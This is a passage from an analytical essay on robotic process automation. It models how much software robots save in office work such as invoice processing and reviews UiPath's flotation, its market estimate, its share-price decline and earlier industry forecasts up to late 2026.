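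## Why automating existing steps saved less than forecast

Most firms stopped at a few robots even though the robots they had usually worked. Much of the reason is that the robots saved less than forecast. The 2012 price comparison assumed that a robot took over a clerk's whole job. In practice, a robot did only some of the steps, could not finish every case and needed people to look after it.

### The saving in one department

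Suppose that twenty accounts clerks do the invoice work described earlier. The share of their time that robots save is

saving = s(1 − e) − m

Here s is the share of working time spent on steps a robot can do, and e is the share of that work that returns to people because of exceptions. The last term, m, is the time people spend supervising and repairing the robots, as a share of the department's original working time.

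If clerks spend half their time opening, typing, comparing and filing, s is 0.5. With e at 0.2 and m at 0.1, the saving is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3, or 30 percent. In an office of twenty clerks, the robots take over the work of ten, but two clerks are still needed for the work the robots can't finish and two more to supervise the robots, so the saving is six clerks.

Sarah Burnett of the research firm Everest Group, in Information Age's *Burnett*, also puts the typical saving at about 30 percent, comparing the cost of a process before and after automation. Many other values of s, e and m would give the same result, so the match does not confirm the values used here. The formula also leaves out licences, which a comparison of costs should include. In 2012 Fersht and Slaby described robots that cost $10,000 a year and typically replaced 1.7 people each, so our department would need about five.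 The licences reduce the saving from 30 to 27 percent at Fersht and Slaby's onshore cost of $80,000 per worker, and to 22 percent at their offshore cost of $30,000.

The table changes the three terms, leaving licences out again.

| Department | s | e | m | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 percent |
| More of the work suits a robot | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 46 percent |
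| Less of the work suits a robot | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14 percent |
| Exceptions take more of the time | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 percent |
| Robots need more supervision | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 percent |
| All three are unfavourable | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −2 percent |

Firms could easily overestimate s. The consultancy AlixPartners found that many companies outside financial services had processes that were not standard or repetitive enough for robots, and that standardising them could be a major project in itself.

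They could also underestimate e, the share of the work taken up by exceptions, because they usually count exceptions as a share of cases. Bartolini (2026), in *AP in 2026*, surveyed 194 managers in accounts payable ("AP") and related departments and found that 19.9 percent of invoices were exceptions, almost exactly the 0.2 assumed here. In the first section's example, 1,000 invoices a month took an average of four minutes each. If the 800 simple ones take three minutes each and the 200 exceptions take eight, exceptions account for 40 percent of the time. The saving is then 20 percent instead of 30, although a vendor could truthfully report that its robots complete four invoices in five. Technical faults in the robots would reduce the saving further.

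Point for point, m affects the saving most. Raising m by ten points reduces the saving by ten points, compared with five for the same rise in e. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which describes an interview study of RPA in accounting, reports that companies frequently underestimated the cost of maintenance and security. Much of this cost is fixed. The business supplier's two monitors make m 0.1 for a twenty-person process, but they would make it 0.5 for a four-person one, which is more than the 0.4 that the robots save in the starting case.

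As Burnett put it, "30% of a small process isn't much". A firm that spends 1 percent of its budget on a process and saves 30 percent of that cuts its total costs by 0.3 percent.

### Faster robots and waiting invoices

A very fast robot does not make the whole job very fast. If it does its steps k times as quickly as a clerk, and people do the rest at their old speed, the work on each invoice goes faster by a factor of

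1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The benefit robot in Fersht and Slaby's paper took four minutes instead of twelve, so k was 3. If the robot does half of the work (s = 0.5), the whole job becomes 1.5 times as fast. Xchanging's robot Poppy was about 25 times as fast as a person, but with the same s, the job would be only 1.9 times as fast. Even an instantaneous robot could only double the speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Raising s to 0.7 lifts the limit to 3.3 times, and a robot as fast as Poppy would then make the job about three times as fast.

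The formula includes only the time somebody or something spends working on the invoice, but most of the processing time is spent waiting. Bartolini's respondents took an average of 11.6 days to process an invoice. Four minutes of typing is less than a tenth of one percent of that, even counting only eight hours a day. A robot can save more than four minutes if invoices were waiting for a clerk, since it can enter Friday evening's post before Monday. If that removed a full day, processing would still take 10.6 days, and the invoice would still have to wait for the same manager to approve it.

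Slow approvals and a high rate of exceptions were the most common problems in Bartolini's survey, each named by 48 percent of respondents. Faster data entry by a robot helps with neither. In *AP Metrics That Matter*, Schmear (2026) warns that accounts payable managers who measure only their own department's time will miss approval delays and improve only their own part of the process.

Faster processing may not be worth much. In Bartolini's survey, 61 percent of organisations paid invoices on or after the due date, and only 19 percent paid early to get discounts. A firm that pays on day 30 gains little cash by having an invoice ready on day 10 instead of day 11, though it may avoid some late payments and calls from suppliers. Speed is worth more when a customer is waiting, as at O2, where faster replies greatly reduced follow-up calls.

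### Hours saved and salaries saved

Thirty percent of twenty people's time equals six full-time jobs, but whether the firm can stop paying six salaries depends on how it divides the work.

If all twenty clerks sit in one department and can handle any invoice, fourteen can do the remaining work. If they work in four separate teams of five, each team frees up one and a half clerks' time but can lose only one person, so the firm saves four salaries. If there is one clerk in each of twenty offices, each clerk gains about a day and a half a week, and the firm saves no salaries. The firm could report a saving of six FTEs in each case.

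A firm can try to pool scattered work by moving it to a shared service centre, but RPA was supposed to avoid that kind of reorganisation. Pooling is also harder when clerks in different offices know different suppliers, use different systems or do other jobs between invoices. It is harder still with attended robots, which typically save a few minutes at a time, spread across many people's days.

Firms can benefit from the saved hours without cutting jobs. With 30 percent of their time free, the same twenty people could handle about 43 percent more invoices (1 ÷ 0.7), if supervision grew in proportion. A business growing by 10 percent a year could avoid hiring for nearly four years, even with one clerk in each office. Robots can also handle extra work at the end of the month, which reduces spending on overtime and temporary staff. But a finance director who expected to save six salaries in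 the first year would see little change in the payroll.

The hours may also go to useful work that nobody had time for, such as chasing overcharges. This benefit is real, but its value depends on what the clerks do, and six salaries is a poor estimate of it. Crowe's *RPA and Internal Audit* advises firms to decide before launch how they will use the hours. Otherwise the clerks can end up working at a slightly slower pace, which does not help recover the cost of the robots.

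### Whether robots preserve bad processes

Robotic process automation keeps the existing steps, so it can save only part of the cost of a pointless step. Hammer describes an insurance company whose regional offices regularly sent reports to headquarters, where staff filed them without using them. If the reports took up 10 percent of the regional staff's time and a robot could do four-fifths of the work, it would save 8 percent of their time, but the company would have to maintain the robot. Abolishing the reports would save the full 10 percent, with no robot to maintain. O2 made this kind of saving when it stopped checking orders that were almost always correct.

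Hammer argued that many office procedures began as one person's improvised way of handling a job, which later staff copied. In his example, a firm still sends foreign accounts to the corner desk because Mary, who sat there twenty years ago, spoke French. An RPA developer who records the clerks' work would automate that step too.

Hammer also describes a manufacturer whose purchasing department handled every order, however small. Inexpensive items made up about 35 percent of orders, and processing an order for one often cost more than the item. The company let its operating units order directly from approved suppliers and pay with a bank credit card. This eliminated the old purchase forms, which a robot could only have filled in faster.

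Many improvements to invoice processing likewise come from changing what suppliers send. According to Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), the best fifth of accounts payable departments have 47 percent fewer exceptions than the rest, and 1.4 times as many of their suppliers send invoices electronically. Ardent also reports that these departments spend 79 percent less per invoice, but it selected them for low costs and short processing times, so a large gap was inevitable. The lower exception rate is more informative because Ardent did not select for it, but electronic invoices may not be the cause, since well-run departments probably do many other things better too.

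A stronger version of Hammer's argument is that robots make later redesign less likely. Suppose a redesign would cut the cost of a process by 75 percent, as Ford's did, and pay for itself in three years. If robots have already cut the cost by 30 percent, the redesign saves only another 45 percent of the original cost and takes five years to pay for itself. The firm may sensibly decide against it. This pattern appears in the interviews summarised by the American Accounting Association, in which companies often used RPA as a "Band-Aid" for faults in their systems without fixing the causes.

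### The case for a cheap fix

RPA's defenders can reply that companies would seldom have redesigned their processes successfully if they hadn't used robots. Even Hammer admitted that reengineering had "an uncertain result". According to Knowledge Jump's *Business Process Re-engineering (BPR)*, Levi Strauss began redesigning its whole organisation in 1992 and admitted six years later that this had been a mistake.

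Hammer and Champy guessed that 50 to 70 percent of reengineering projects missed the dramatic results they had aimed for. If a successful project saves 75 percent and an unsuccessful one saves nothing, the average saving is between 22.5 and 37.5 percent. The robots' 30 percent falls in the middle of that range, and a firm can get it sooner and with less disruption. The comparison is crude, because few redesigns do as well as Ford's, many that fall short still save something, and robots can also save less than expected. But a cautious manager with a modest budget could reasonably choose robots over a redesign.

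The case for a robot is stronger if the firm needs only a temporary solution. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 to set up and saves $5,000 a month after its running costs. If the firm expects to replace its accounting system in three years, the robot will save $120,000 more than it cost to set up. Redesigning the work around the old system might take almost that long. The mobile phone company in Fersht and Slaby's paper faced a similar choice, because it had only six months to move its customers.

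Temporary fixes often last longer than planned, as the energy utility found when it had to bring its robots back. A robot's budget should therefore include several years of upkeep. One publication in Wewerka and Reichert's review describes RPA as cheap to introduce but potentially costly and tedious to maintain.

The savings formula also omits some benefits. Burnett points out that a mistyped figure takes more work to correct the further it travels, because more people have to trace it. If clerks mistype one invoice in a hundred and each error takes an hour to sort out, a robot that correctly enters 800 invoices a month saves another eight hours a month. Fifteen of the publications Wewerka and Reichert reviewed mention better quality of this kind, and seven mention better compliance, since robots record what they do. That record may be worth more than the clerk's time to a bank that must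 prove to a regulator that it carried out a check.

O2 did both, removing unnecessary work first and then automating much of the rest. This order is usually better because the firm avoids paying to build robots for steps it is about to abolish, but it requires someone with the authority and time to ask what each step is for.

### The hardest cases stay with people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who try to eliminate an unreliable human operator still leave that person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". She was writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where an operator has to watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

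Bainbridge identified several problems with this arrangement. Operators lose skills they rarely use, so a former expert may be clumsy in an emergency, when the job is hardest. Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They are also bad at watching for rare faults, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Asking them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

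Simple invoices gave the clerks practice and a rest from difficult ones. Once the robot processes them, the clerks see mainly mismatches, illegible documents and disputes. If being less familiar with ordinary invoices makes the clerks take ten minutes per exception instead of eight, the 200 exceptions take 33 hours a month instead of 27. The robot then saves only half the time the invoices used to take, and the department's overall saving drops from 20 to 15 percent.

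The firm may also need clerks with more experience, who cost more, and it has removed the simple work that new clerks used to learn on. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. In an office, the problem might appear only years later, when the robot breaks and everyone who knew how to enter an invoice by hand has retired.

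Bainbridge qualifies her argument by noting that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the greatest need for training may be at the plants whose automation works best. A clerk who handles 200 exceptions a month is unlikely to forget how invoices work. Clerks are more likely to forget when a robot completes 99 percent of its cases or does a task entirely alone.

Office workers also have more time than pilots to respond when automation fails. If an accounting robot stops, the firm usually has hours or days to work out what to do. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see which findings might apply to office work. It considered the loss of skills relevant but questioned how far lessons from plane crashes and nuclear accidents carry over. It proposes research questions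 and does not measure the effect in offices. The interviews on accounting robots do report that employees may forget how to do a task by hand, though the summary gives no figure for how often this happened.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three other fields that depend heavily on technology and found that these problems persisted even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

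### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers while barely raising productivity. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Automating some of the tasks raises productivity by approximately

gain = a × c

where a is those tasks' share of total costs and c is the proportion by which automation lowers the cost of doing them.

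Suppose machines take over the work of eight of our twenty clerks, so that a is 0.4 for the department. If the machines cost 90 percent as much as the clerks did, c is 0.1 and productivity rises by 4 percent. If they cost 20 percent as much, c is 0.8 and productivity rises by 32 percent. Eight clerks lose their jobs in both cases. If tasks like these made up 1 percent of the costs of the whole economy, the one-off productivity gain would be 0.1 percent with the expensive machines and 0.8 percent with the cheap ones.

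The size of the savings matters to workers as well as owners. When automation cuts costs a lot, firms can lower their prices and sell more, so they need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Economists call this the productivity effect, and it can offset some of the job losses. So-so automation displaces workers without creating much new demand. In a survey of the research, Restrepo finds wide support for the displacement effect. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu's example of a so-so technology is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its assembly plant in Fremont, California, which Toyota had revived without many robots. The attempt caused delays and breakdowns, and Elon Musk later called it a mistake.

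RPA fits only part of this description. In the starting case, the robots do the net work of eight clerks and need two supervisors and about $50,000 of licences. At Fersht and Slaby's onshore wage, the supervisors and licences cost about a third as much as the eight clerks, so c is 0.67. Even offshore, it is 0.54. The savings on the tasks themselves were large, but the total gain was modest, mainly because a was small, as firms found few tasks that suited the robots. Deloitte estimated the gain at 0.15 percent of revenue for a large company.

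The term "so-so automation" fits small processes better. Paying two people to monitor the robots in a four-person process could cost more than the robots save, which would make c negative. But firms seldom displaced many workers this way, because they stopped after a few attempts. Where RPA did reduce employment noticeably, as at O2's Indian provider and the energy utility's, the volume of work was large and the savings were probably substantial. The term therefore describes many disappointing robots fairly well, but not the best deployments.

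### Gains that arrive late

The most favourable argument for a disappointing technology is that its benefits are still to come. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) develops this argument for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are used throughout the economy and keep improving. To benefit from one, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its staff and develop new products. It pays for these investments now, but they are mostly not counted as assets in its accounts or in official statistics.

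Suppose ten clerks process 10,000 invoices a month. Their firm asks two of them to spend a year developing a better process, so the other eight handle 8,000. Measured output per clerk falls from 1,000 to 800, although the two are producing something valuable. The next year, all ten use the new process and handle 14,000 a month. Measured output rises to 1,400 per clerk, which overstates that year's improvement because some of it came from the earlier, uncounted work. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. Factories that rebuilt their layouts around electric motors followed a similar course.

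Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if it included the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. When a company's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they count part of the difference as hidden investment in new processes and skills. This method works only if investors value companies correctly. During a bubble, it would count inflated share prices as hidden assets, so it cannot show whether a boom is justified.

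In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a dip among factories that adopted AI, and later growth only among those that survived it. They attributed the dip mainly to real disruption rather than faulty measurement.

The J-curve does little to explain RPA's disappointing savings, because it depends on firms reorganising, and RPA's main attraction was that they did not have to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude "incremental innovations that do not transform productive activity", which they expect ordinary statistics to capture well. A firm that left its invoice process unchanged and used a robot to do the typing had made no hidden investment that could produce gains later.

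According to AlixPartners, RPA programmes typically began with excitement and some early successes. A couple of years later, the company running the programme had a smaller automation team than it had planned, doing minor jobs. We would expect this if companies automated their most suitable processes first, so that each later robot saved less.

RPA may still have had delayed benefits. To build a robot, a firm must write down exactly how a process works, and that description also helps if the firm later redesigns the process. Burnett suggested that RPA had led managers to consider other kinds of automation, including APIs that they had avoided because they didn't want to involve the IT department. These benefits are hard to measure, and a firm would get them only if it went on to use its documentation or build the APIs.

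### Limits of scripted robots and of partial automation

Some of the shortfall came from how software robots worked, and better technology could reduce that part. The rest would occur with any system that automates only part of a job. The table divides each term of the savings formula into these two parts.

| Term | Particular to scripted robots | Common to partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| s, work it can do | Cannot follow free text or unfamiliar layouts | Some steps need a person's authority or negotiation |
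| e, exceptions | Cases that the rules' author did not foresee | Real disagreements, such as a missing delivery |
| m, supervision | Repairs after screens change; rewriting rules | Checking results when mistakes are expensive |

A program that could read any invoice and cope with a redesigned screen would improve all three terms. If s rose to 0.7, e fell to 0.1 and m fell to 0.05, the saving would be 58 percent, nearly double the saving in the starting case. The program still could not determine whether a supplier had delivered 90 parts or 100. If people could not predict its mistakes, they might have to check more of its work, so m could rise even as repairs became rarer.

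The formula does not include the other limits. Invoices would still wait for managers to approve them, and clerks would still lose practice, perhaps more if the program handled nearly everything. The program could also make a pointless report so easy to produce that nobody abolished it. A 58 percent saving equals the work of more than eleven of the twenty clerks, but if each clerk worked in a different office, the firm would still need twenty people until it reorganised the work.

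## Investment, the UiPath flotation and the forecasts checked, 2016 to 2026

Robots might save a suitable department a third of its clerks' time, but most firms found few such departments. Investors expected far more, and in early 2021 they valued UiPath, the largest RPA vendor, at more than fifty times its annual revenue. Its shares later lost most of their value, although its revenue kept growing and it eventually made a profit.

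### Analysts, vendors and consultancies

In November 2018, Gartner (2018) put RPA at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", the top of its hype cycle. In this model, expectations of a new technology peak, collapse and then partly recover. In the same announcement, Gartner forecast that yearly spending on RPA software would rise from $680 million to $2.4 billion by 2022, and that 85 percent of large organisations would be using it by then.

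In June 2019, Gartner (2019) named RPA the fastest-growing part of the world market for business software, with revenue up 63 percent in a year. UiPath's revenue had grown sevenfold, from $15.7 million to $114.8 million, which moved it from fifth place to first among RPA vendors. These growth rates were high partly because the market was tiny. All the vendors together had added $327 million in sales.

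UiPath's slogan was a robot for every person. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), the prospectus for its flotation, promised a "fully automated enterprise" and described the software as "only limited by the use cases that human users can conceive". UiPath also told investors that customers could find efficiencies "without materially changing business processes", the approach Hammer had attacked in 1990.

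Consultancies helped spread the message. According to the prospectus, UiPath had more than 3,700 business partners that sold or installed its software, including Accenture, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Deloitte, EY and KPMG had also produced or supported much of the best-known research and advice on RPA, and EY was a UiPath customer as well. These firms could therefore earn fees by installing robots for the companies they advised on whether to use them. The consultancies also published unflattering figures, but they usually presented them as problems that a client could solve with more help.

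### How five financial firms came to buy robots

*Organizational adoption of Robotic Process Automation* (Kaniadakis and Linturn, 2022) examined how enthusiasm for RPA spread to five banks, insurers and insurance-service companies, using interviews with 12 people who had worked on the projects. A senior manager started the project in four of the firms, and four of the five projects began between 2016 and 2018, when interest in RPA was rising fastest.

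At one insurance-service company, the IT director recalled the finance chief and chief executive saying at a board meeting that "there's a lot of people doing stuff with RPA, shouldn't we be doing stuff?" At a large insurer, consultants and vendors had told the chief executive that robots would reduce headcount, and the IT team had to check whether this was true. At the fifth firm, a medium-sized bank, an analyst and a manager in IT proposed RPA themselves. They had heard of it partly through investment news about the vendors, so the vendors' fundraising also served as advertising. The project lost its support when the bank's chief operating officer left.

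All five firms decided to use RPA before looking for processes to automate, and consultants helped four of them search. The large insurer's first list had 14 candidates, and one part of a large bank identified 40 or 50. The bank then found that its processes varied much more between regions and products than it had assumed. Its automation manager said that the business case "pretty much evaporated", or became so complex that the consultants would need far longer to build the robots. Staff in several firms said that APIs would have been too slow or expensive, but Kaniadakis and Linturn found little sign that anyone had properly compared them with RPA.

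The large insurer eventually automated 114 processes and saved over 30,000 hours. If that is a yearly figure, it equals about 17 full-time jobs in a company of 7,000 people, or 0.25 percent of its staff. The average process saved 263 hours, about 15 percent of one job. The firms generally moved the people to other work instead of cutting jobs.

The search also helped managers discover problems that clerks had put up with for years. At the medium-sized bank, for example, staff kept updating systems that nobody used. The firms could have looked for such waste without buying any robots, but apparently had not. Five adopters in one industry are too few to establish how common this kind of purchase was, but they do show how sales could grow quickly before anyone knew how much work the robots would save.

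### Funding before the flotation

Private investors valued the vendors mainly on their growth. In late 2019, investors who put $290 million into Automation Anywhere valued the company at $6.8 billion, about 63 times Gartner's estimate of its revenue for the previous year, according to Kaniadakis and Linturn. UiPath raised $225 million in mid-2020 at a valuation of $10.2 billion. Blue Prism had been on the stock market since 2016.

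UiPath raised money privately for the last time in early 2021. According to its prospectus, it sold about 12 million shares for $750 million, so investors paid roughly $62 a share. Counting stock options and shares promised to staff, that price valued the company at about $34 billion, more than three times its mid-2020 valuation. UiPath's ARR had grown by less than half in the meantime, from just over $400 million to $580 million. Most of the increase in valuation came from investors paying more for each dollar of ARR, about $59 instead of $25.

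### Revenue, losses and customers in the prospectus

UiPath's financial year ends on 31 January. The prospectus gives these figures for the last two years before the flotation:

| | Year to January 2020 | Year to January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $336 million | $608 million |
| Sales and marketing costs | $483 million | $380 million |
| Net loss | $520 million | $92 million |
| Net retention | 153 percent | 145 percent |
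| Customers | 6,009 | 7,968 |
| Customers with ARR of $100,000 or more | 597 | 1,002 |
| Customers with ARR of $1 million or more | 43 | 89 |

In the first of these years, UiPath spent $1.44 on sales and marketing for every dollar of revenue, which supports Forrester's 2019 complaint that investors' money was paying for some of the vendors' growth. A year later it spent only 63 cents per dollar of revenue, and revenue still rose by 81 percent. The pandemic helped lower spending by reducing travel and events, but UiPath was clearly becoming more efficient.

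UiPath's net retention of 145 percent meant that its customers from a year earlier were together paying 45 percent more, even after subtracting those who had left. UiPath also reported gross retention of 97 percent, meaning that customers who left had accounted for only 3 percent of ARR. UiPath did not count a firm that cut its order from fifty robots to five as having left, so gross retention could be high even if many customers were disappointed. Net retention was very high even though it includes such cuts.

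UiPath's 89 largest customers, about 1 percent of the total, provided 35 percent of its revenue, or about $2.4 million each. Another 6,966 customers (87 percent) each paid less than $100,000 and together provided a quarter of revenue. They paid an average of about $22,000, enough for two robots at the $10,000 a year that Fersht and Slaby had quoted in 2012. UiPath's revenue could therefore rise rapidly while surveys found that most adopters had only a few robots, because a small number of firms were buying a great deal.

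### How UiPath arrived at a $60 billion market

UiPath estimated in its prospectus that the world market for its products was worth more than $60 billion a year. The research firm IDC had put its closest equivalent market, "intelligent process automation", at $17 billion in 2020 and $30 billion by 2024. The consultancy Bain, using a broad definition of automation software, estimated about $65 billion.

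UiPath calculated its figure in four steps:

1. It counted the companies in the world with at least 200 employees.
2. It divided them into three groups by size, with boundaries at 5,000 and 20,000 employees.
3. Within each group, it ranked its own customers by ARR, leaving out any below $10,000, and took the 90th percentile, the amount that only one customer in ten exceeded.
4. It multiplied that amount by the number of companies in the group and added up the three results.

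The estimate therefore assumes that every company with 200 employees will buy RPA and spend as much on it as one of today's biggest spenders. UiPath justified the second assumption by saying that a customer at the 90th percentile had "broadly deployed" its software, but most customers had not got that far.

UiPath did not publish the 90th percentile for each group, but its customer counts allow a rough estimate for all customers. About 12.6 percent had ARR of at least $100,000 and 1.1 percent had at least $1 million, so the 90th percentile was probably near $125,000. The average was $73,000. If the ratio between the average and the 90th percentile were the same in every group, using the average would reduce the market estimate from $60 billion to $35 billion, and using the $22,000 that most customers typically paid would reduce it to about $11 billion. Even these lower estimates assume that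 every company buys. At $125,000 each, a $60 billion market would need 480,000 customers, sixty times as many as UiPath had.

The best argument for UiPath's method is that its customers spent much more over time. Those that first bought in the year to January 2016 had raised their combined ARR from $395,000 to $22.7 million by 2021, a 57-fold increase. If existing customers kept spending 45 percent more every year, one paying $22,000 would reach $125,000 in less than five years. The prospectus also cites a Forrester estimate of 1.69 billion knowledge workers, so a $60 billion market could look small, at only about $36 a year for each of them.

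Later results support the lower figures. By October 2026, net retention had fallen to 108 percent. At that rate, a customer paying $22,000 would need more than 22 years to reach $125,000. Investors could not have known this in 2021, but they could have seen that the estimate depended on thousands of firms that had bought very little continuing to increase their spending rapidly.

### From $56 a share to $11

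UiPath's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021) proposed a price of $43 to $50 a share. A week later UiPath raised the range to $52 to $54, and on 20 April 2021 it set the final price at $56. This was still a tenth below the price private investors had paid a few months earlier. Existing shareholders supplied 61 percent of the shares on offer.

The shares closed at about $69 on their first day and reached about $85 in May. Trefis, an investment data site, gives their yearly returns from then on, alongside those of a group of similar companies and the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

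| Period | UiPath | Similar companies | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (UiPath from April) | −37 percent | +2 percent | +27 percent |
| 2022 | −71 percent | −45 percent | −19 percent |
| 2023 | +95 percent | +44 percent | +24 percent |
| 2024 | −49 percent | +33 percent | +23 percent |
| 2025 | +29 percent | +8 percent | +16 percent |
| 2026, to mid-February | −32 percent | −27 percent | 0 percent |

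Applying these returns to the first day's close gives share prices of about $13 at the end of 2022, $25 at the end of 2023 and $13 at the end of 2024. The shares briefly traded below $10 in April 2025. On 14 February 2026 they stood at $11.32, 80 percent below the flotation price.

By February 2026, UiPath's revenue had grown to about two and a half times its earlier level, but its share price had fallen because investors were paying much less for each dollar of revenue. The company was worth 48 times its yearly revenue when its shares cost $56, and 3.9 times in February 2026. If investors had still been willing to pay 48 times revenue, each share would have cost about $140.

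### How much was due to interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5 percent in 2023. When safe investments pay more, investors pay less today for future profits, especially distant ones. If the return they require rises from 6 to 9 percent, a dollar of profit due in two years loses 5 percent of its present value, while a dollar due in ten years loses 24 percent. Investors expected most of UiPath's profits to come many years later, so higher rates were bound to hurt its shares more than those of an established manufacturer.

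Higher rates can hardly explain the whole fall. In this example, a profit would have to be 44 years away to lose 71 percent of its value, as UiPath's shares did in 2022. The similar companies are a better guide, since higher rates affected them too. They lost 45 percent that year, so $100 invested in them became $55, while $100 invested in UiPath became $29. On this measure, UiPath would have lost 45 percent of its value anyway, and it lost nearly half of the rest for reasons specific to the company.

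The gap had widened by the end of 2024, when the similar companies were 5 percent above their level of three years before and UiPath was still 71 percent below its own. These figures depend on which companies Trefis chose. But the group's full recovery while rates were still high is strong evidence that rates were not UiPath's main problem by 2024. At the start of 2026, by contrast, UiPath fell steeply and the other companies fell almost as much.

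### Microsoft, Blue Prism's sale and changes at UiPath

Gartner warned in 2019 that the market would look very different within three years because large software companies such as Microsoft, IBM and SAP were moving into it. Microsoft bought Softomotive, a small RPA vendor, in May 2020. In March 2021, seven weeks before UiPath's flotation, Microsoft made its desktop RPA program free to users of Windows 10.

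The free version was for attended robots, and firms still had to pay for unattended ones and for central management, so it was a weak substitute for a large installation such as O2's. It was a much greater threat to the idea of a robot for every person, because most of those robots would be attended, and a firm might not pay for an office assistant when one came free with Windows. UiPath's revenue continued to grow, so the free product did not stop firms from buying. But it may have made it harder to raise prices or to sell a few robots to each of thousands of small customers, which the $60 billion estimate required.

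SS&C, an American company that makes software for financial firms, bought Blue Prism in March 2022 for about £1.24 billion. That was some 25 times Blue Prism's value when it floated six years earlier, although part of the increase came from new shares it had issued since. Automation Anywhere remained private, so no public share price shows what happened to its $6.8 billion valuation.

UiPath changed its chief executive twice in 2024. Rob Enslin, who had joined from Google in 2022 to run the company jointly with Dines, took over alone in February. At the end of May, Enslin resigned, UiPath cut its sales forecast, and the shares fell by about a third in a day. Dines returned to the job, and in July the company said it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. UiPath had also laid off staff in 2019, when its sales were growing far faster, so job cuts alone are weak evidence about demand.

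Outside shareholders had almost no way to force a change of direction. Dines's shares carry 35 votes each, and according to UiPath's annual report, they gave him about 84 percent of the votes in January 2026.

### Growth and profit up to December 2026

UiPath's revenue rose 13 percent to $1.611 billion in the year to January 2026, according to Circlo, more than two and a half times the figure in the prospectus. Parameter reports that UiPath made a net profit of $282 million, the company's first for a full year. UiPath (2026) announced that it had finished buying back $1 billion of its own shares and would buy back up to $500 million more.

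The results published on 3 December 2026 continued this pattern. Dina reports that quarterly revenue rose 12 percent to $461 million. ARR also rose 12 percent, to the $1.998 billion given earlier. Under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, UiPath made an operating profit of $80 million, or 17 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with an operating loss of 18 cents per dollar in the year before the flotation.

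Investors were still disappointed. In September, UiPath had forecast ARR of $2.065 billion to $2.070 billion for the end of January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *UiPath Q2 FY27* (2026). In December it lowered the forecast to $2.045 billion to $2.050 billion, partly because of exchange rates. The new forecast implies growth of about 10.5 percent for the year. *Erwartungen übertroffen* (2026) reports that the shares dropped 11.2 percent in after-hours trading, but *UiPath-Aktie* (2026) reports a fall of only about 4 percent the following day.

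UiPath's shares had fallen further in September, by 16.4 percent in a day. StockStory's *Why UiPath (PATH) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) reports that management blamed slower decisions by customers who were working out how to combine scripted robots with AI. About $200 million of UiPath's ARR in January 2026 came from AI products, so its total revenue no longer measures RPA alone.

### Which forecasts came true

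Forecasts of spending on RPA software were too low. In September 2020, Gartner (2020) expected revenue of $1.89 billion in 2021. Two years later, Gartner (2022) reported that the market had grown 31 percent in 2021 and would grow another 19.5 percent in 2022, to $2.9 billion. This implies revenue of about $2.4 billion in 2021, a level that Gartner had forecast in 2018 for 2022. The $2.9 billion is an estimate made partway through the year, and vendors were adding other products that may have counted as RPA.

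Its forecast that 85 percent of large organisations would use some RPA by the end of 2022 may also have been right. UiPath alone had 63 percent of the world's 500 largest companies as customers in January 2021, and others used Blue Prism, Automation Anywhere or Microsoft. But a company with two robots counts as a user, so the forecast could come true even if companies automated little of their work. In 2017 Deloitte predicted near-universal adoption within five years across a wider range of organisations, which did not happen.

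The most consequential prediction was that robots would replace offshore clerks. The title of HfS's 2012 paper called robots a threat to low-cost outsourcing. India's technology and outsourcing industry then employed about 3 million people, by its trade association's count. By 2023 it employed more than 5 million. Over about the same period, employment in the Philippine industry grew from under 800,000 to about 1.7 million.

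These totals include programmers and call-centre staff, whose jobs RPA did not threaten, and the industry might have grown faster without robots. O2's provider in India lost work to the robots. The totals rule out the collapse that some readers of the 2012 comparison expected, but growth in other jobs could have hidden a slow loss of data-entry jobs.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gartner, 2018: RPA software revenue of $2.4 billion in 2022 | Too low. Gartner's 2022 estimate was $2.9 billion |
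| Gartner, 2020: $1.89 billion in 2021 | Too low. The figure was about $2.4 billion |
| Gartner, 2018: 85 percent of large organisations using RPA by the end of 2022 | Probably close, but two robots are enough to count |
| Deloitte, 2017: near-universal adoption within five years | Wrong. About a quarter had not adopted it |
| HfS, 2012: robots threaten low-cost outsourcing | True of some contracts. Total employment rose in India and the Philippines |
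| UiPath, 2021: a market of more than $60 billion | No date given. UiPath's ARR in October 2026 was 3 percent of this |

The forecasts of software sales were the most accurate, and those of the effects on work were the least. Firms could buy software because executives wanted to try it, but to replace large numbers of people, the robots had to do most of the work in many processes, and they usually couldn't.

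### Was it a bubble?

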